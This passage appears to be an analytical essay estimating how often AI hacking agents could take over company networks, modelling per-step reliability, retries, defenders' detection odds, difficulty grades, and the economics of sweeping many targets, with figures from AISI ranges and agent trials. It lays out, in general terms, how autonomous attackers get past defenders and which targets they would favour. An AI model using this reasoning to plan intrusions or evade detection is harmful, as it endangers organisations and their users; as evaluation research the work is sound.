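These results depend on what counts as a step. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* groups the 32 steps of The Last Ones into nine milestones. An agent with a 90% chance of completing each milestone would finish the range 39% of the time, while an agent with a 90% chance of completing each step would finish it 3% of the time. The testers' counts also leave out dead ends, so for a six-step path, the 90% chance has to include finding each step as well as carrying it out.

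Retries change the results even more. If an agent with a 90% chance of completing each step can retry a failed step once, with the same chance of success, its reliability per step rises to 99% and its chance of completing 32 steps rises from 3% to 72%. Real agents do retry, so the following estimates of reliability per step include retries. Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, which in this model requires a reliability of about 96.3% per step. The newer checkpoint finished in 6 of 10, which requires about 98.4%, so a gain of about two percentage points per step doubles the success rate.

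The same ten attempts suggest that the steps aren't equally hard. If every step had the same 96.3% chance of success, the seven failed attempts should have ended after about 12 steps on average. AISI's average of 22 steps for all ten attempts implies that the failed ones completed about 18. Seven attempts are too few to be sure, but the pattern would make sense if the model handled most of the range easily and got stuck at a few hard steps.

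### Where agents fail

Agents often fail between the stages of an attack rather than within them. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes a review in which five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, examined 111 studies. Agents lost track of which password belonged to which account, which sessions were still open and which routes still worked. They also took plausible output as proof that an action had succeeded. In one benchmark, agents could handle separate stages, but only 31% of complete attacks succeeded.

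Such mistakes make the steps dependent on one another. An agent that files a password under the wrong account at step 3 may fail at steps 5, 8 and 9 for the same reason, and repeating those steps won't help. The researchers traced most failures in lateral movement to outdated information about the network. An agent has more to keep track of in an ordinary company network, with thousands of machines and employees who change their passwords, than in a range with 20 machines.

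The studies date from 2025 and 2026, so many tested models that are now well behind the best. The Astra models' long, successful runs on Zero Energy suggest that losing track of the attack is no longer a serious obstacle for them, at least on a small network.

Researchers disagree about whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a long task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of AI agents in business, reports that the risk accelerates and that performance can collapse within 16 steps. If that also holds for hacking, the 3% chance of success for a 32-step attack is too high. Ord has since concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on.

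Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of success against task length can't show whether an agent's reliability changes during a task, because tasks also differ in hidden ways. Suppose an agent's reliability is 99% per step on half of all networks and 81% on the other half. The average is 90%, but the agent completes 32 steps 36% of the time, compared with 3% if its reliability were 90% on every network. Nearly all the successes come from the easier networks. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that the agent became more reliable as it went along, although its reliability on each network never changed.

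Hidden differences also make retries less useful. Zhao cites an analysis of tests by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. When a model attempted the same task several times, all the attempts ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent. METR's tasks are mostly about software rather than hacking, but an agent that doesn't understand certificate services will probably fail on every route that requires them. The 78% for two routes is therefore a best case, and the true figure could be close to the 53% for one.

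### The chance of being caught

Now suppose the agent never makes a mistake, but defenders have a 5% chance of catching and stopping it at each step. Its chance of getting through n steps is 0.95ⁿ, which is 74% for six steps, 57% for 11 and 19% for 32.

A rate of 5% per step is plausible. Over six steps, it means that defenders stop 26% of attacks. By the rough calculation from Rapid7's 2018–19 figures, defenders noticed testers inside the network in about 28% of internal tests. But noticing an intruder is easier than removing one, and an AI agent might be noisier than a person.

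| Assumptions | 6 steps | 11 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% reliability, no defenders | 53% | 31% | 3% |
| 90% reliability, one retry per failed step, no defenders | 94% | 90% | 72% |
| Perfect reliability, 5% chance of being stopped | 74% | 57% | 19% |
| 90% reliability, 5% chance of being stopped | 39% | 18% | 0.7% |
| The same, with one retry per failed step | 67% | 48% | 12% |

In the last row, each retry carries another 5% chance of being stopped, but retrying still helps a lot because only one step in ten needs a second attempt. On a real network the risk could be higher, since failed attempts can raise alarms or lock accounts.

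The detection calculation goes wrong mainly because detection rates differ between organizations, as they did between the government body and the water utility in CISA's 2026 exercises. Suppose that half of all companies never catch anyone, while the other half have a 10% chance of catching the attacker at each step. The average chance is still 5% per step, but 52% of 32-step attacks now go undetected instead of 19%, because extra steps add no risk at the companies that never catch anyone.

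Catching the attacker early isn't enough either. In a *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* test on a simulated company network, a small AI model acting as defender noticed the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 did and removed malicious programs that Opus had left in place. But it didn't change the stolen passwords, and it locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. In another of the study's scenarios, the small model did as well as Opus because the network was already hardened.

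So AISI's caveat matters a great deal at organizations like the water utility but very little at those like the government body. The testers' statistics don't show how many organizations there are of each kind.

### What the difficulty grades imply

In 2023, Positive Technologies graded the easiest path to domain administrator as low in difficulty at 38% of organisations, medium at 50% and, by subtraction, high at about 12%. An automated attacker that beats every low-grade network, half of the medium ones and none of the others would take over

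0.38 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.63, or 63%.

With the 2021–22 grades, the same attacker would take over 75% of companies. That difference comes from only a few companies in two small samples, so even the first digit of the 63% is uncertain.

Nobody has measured how often AI agents succeed at each of these grades. The nearest equivalent is in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills. Irregular had the model attack current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted weakness. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 63% of the easy tasks and 30% of the medium ones, up from 14% and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If those rates applied to Positive Technologies' grades, GPT-6 Astra would gain control of 39% of the networks, plus any high-grade ones where it succeeded.

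That is probably too low, because each source uses "easy" differently. Positive Technologies would probably not rate an attack on an up-to-date product with no known weakness as low difficulty, even if Irregular calls it easy.

A deeper problem is that people assigned the grades, and AI agents don't find the same things hard. ARTEMIS struggled with graphical interfaces that any tester can use, while GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy with methods that most testers would probably grade as high difficulty. AISI had spent five months designing and building the range, and Constantin reports that its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected it to hold "for a lot longer". If the builders misjudged how hard the range would be for AI, a tester's grade is an unreliable way to predict which company networks an AI agent can take over.

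The assumption that the attacker beats none of the high-grade networks is therefore out of date for the best models when nobody interferes with them. It may still be roughly right for cheaper models and for products with a fixed library of techniques.

### Comparing ranges with live networks

The best way to settle the argument would be to run the same attacker on a range and on a large sample of company networks, and count domain takeovers on both. No published study has done this for an AI agent, but a few have done part of it.

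*Incalmo* (2025), a paper on a research system of the same name, describes ten lab networks modelled on real attacks and network layouts. One is a 50-machine replica of the network of Equifax, the American credit agency, built with the layout, services and weaknesses described in the public report on its breach. These weaknesses are realistic but may not be typical, because such reports cover only networks that somebody has broken into.

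Markovic reports that Incalmo reached its targets in 37 of 40 lab environments, while the best competing system did so in 3. But in the university trial, Lin and colleagues found that Incalmo stalled while still mapping the network, because its plan of tasks was too rigid, and it reported no weaknesses. The trial wasn't entirely fair to Incalmo, which could accept only a list of targets, not the full instructions that most of the other agents received.

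Two other agents in the trial stopped too soon. Codex declared itself finished in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while the professionals kept finding weaknesses throughout their roughly ten hours. ARTEMIS kept going by splitting its work into sessions and summarising its progress between them.

These differences barely showed up on an ordinary hacking benchmark. With the same model, GPT-5, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of the benchmark's challenges and CyAgent solved 45.9%. On the university network, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 points and CyAgent scored 19.4. Endurance and planning mattered far more among the network's 8,000 machines than in the benchmark's short, separate challenges.

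These results suggest that ranges make AI attackers look better than they are, but they date from 2025 and come from a network without Active Directory. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of AI penetration testing, concludes that existing multi-machine ranges are too small, simple and static to support general conclusions about large company networks. The British government's article *When AI leaves the lab* makes the same point about synthetic tests in general.

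AISI has also used a more direct method, running several models against a staging copy of its own systems with the same detection and defences as the originals. Every model found weaknesses worth fixing, though that isn't a domain takeover. A company could use the same method to learn how an AI agent would fare against its own domain, which it can't learn from an industry average.

### Choosing a target

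Suppose that an automated attacker can take over one network in 20 within an hour. If it spends an hour on each of 100 networks, it will take over

100 × 0.05 = 5

of them on average. Its chance of taking over at least one is over 99% (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). An equally skilled attacker that wants one particular company has a 5% chance in the first hour.

The attacker with 100 targets can try them all and give up on any that prove difficult, so it only has to beat the easiest networks. An attacker with a fixed target has to deal with whatever that company has, which could be anything from a domain controller with a years-old flaw to a network like Zero Energy. The testers' fastest times are therefore more relevant to the first attacker, while their average times and failures are more relevant to the second.

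One in 20 seems to be at least the right order of magnitude. Positive Technologies' testers took over the domain at one of 23 companies in ten minutes in 2019, and attackers in the PaperCut campaign took over the domains of 3% of their victims. But the testers' fastest takeover in 2023 took 6.5 hours, so attacks with a one-hour limit would have failed at all of that year's companies.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker is already inside all 100 networks. If it could get into only 21% of them from the internet, which was the rate in Rapid7's external tests in 2018–19, the average would fall from five takeovers to one. The PaperCut attacker avoided this problem by picking organisations that all had the same unpatched flaw. Victims chosen this way tend to be similar, so the actual number of takeovers could be far from the average. A shared weakness might let the attacker take over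 dozens of domains, but a single update might also protect them all. The easiest networks to take over may also belong to organisations with little worth stealing.

Sperisen and colleagues give two reasons to expect more sweeps. They had earlier given people up to eight hours and an AI chatbot to solve a set of hacking challenges, and almost nobody solved the harder ones. Claude Code, an agent program from Anthropic, later solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total and without expert guidance. The researchers think it reasonable to assume that novices can already exploit many unpatched systems, or will be able to very soon. They also saw one AI model save time by building on what another model had left on a target. Real networks can offer similar shortcuts because some still contain traces of earlier break-ins.

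For the strongest models, looking for easy targets may not save money. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, or about $11 an hour. At that rate, sweeping 100 networks would cost about $1,100, or $220 for each of the five domains. That is more than the $168 it cost to take over one hardened network by persisting.

But Zero Energy had nobody to interrupt the model. If defenders had a 5% chance of stopping an attack in each hour, only 45% of attacks would last at least 15.4 hours, while 95% would last at least one hour.
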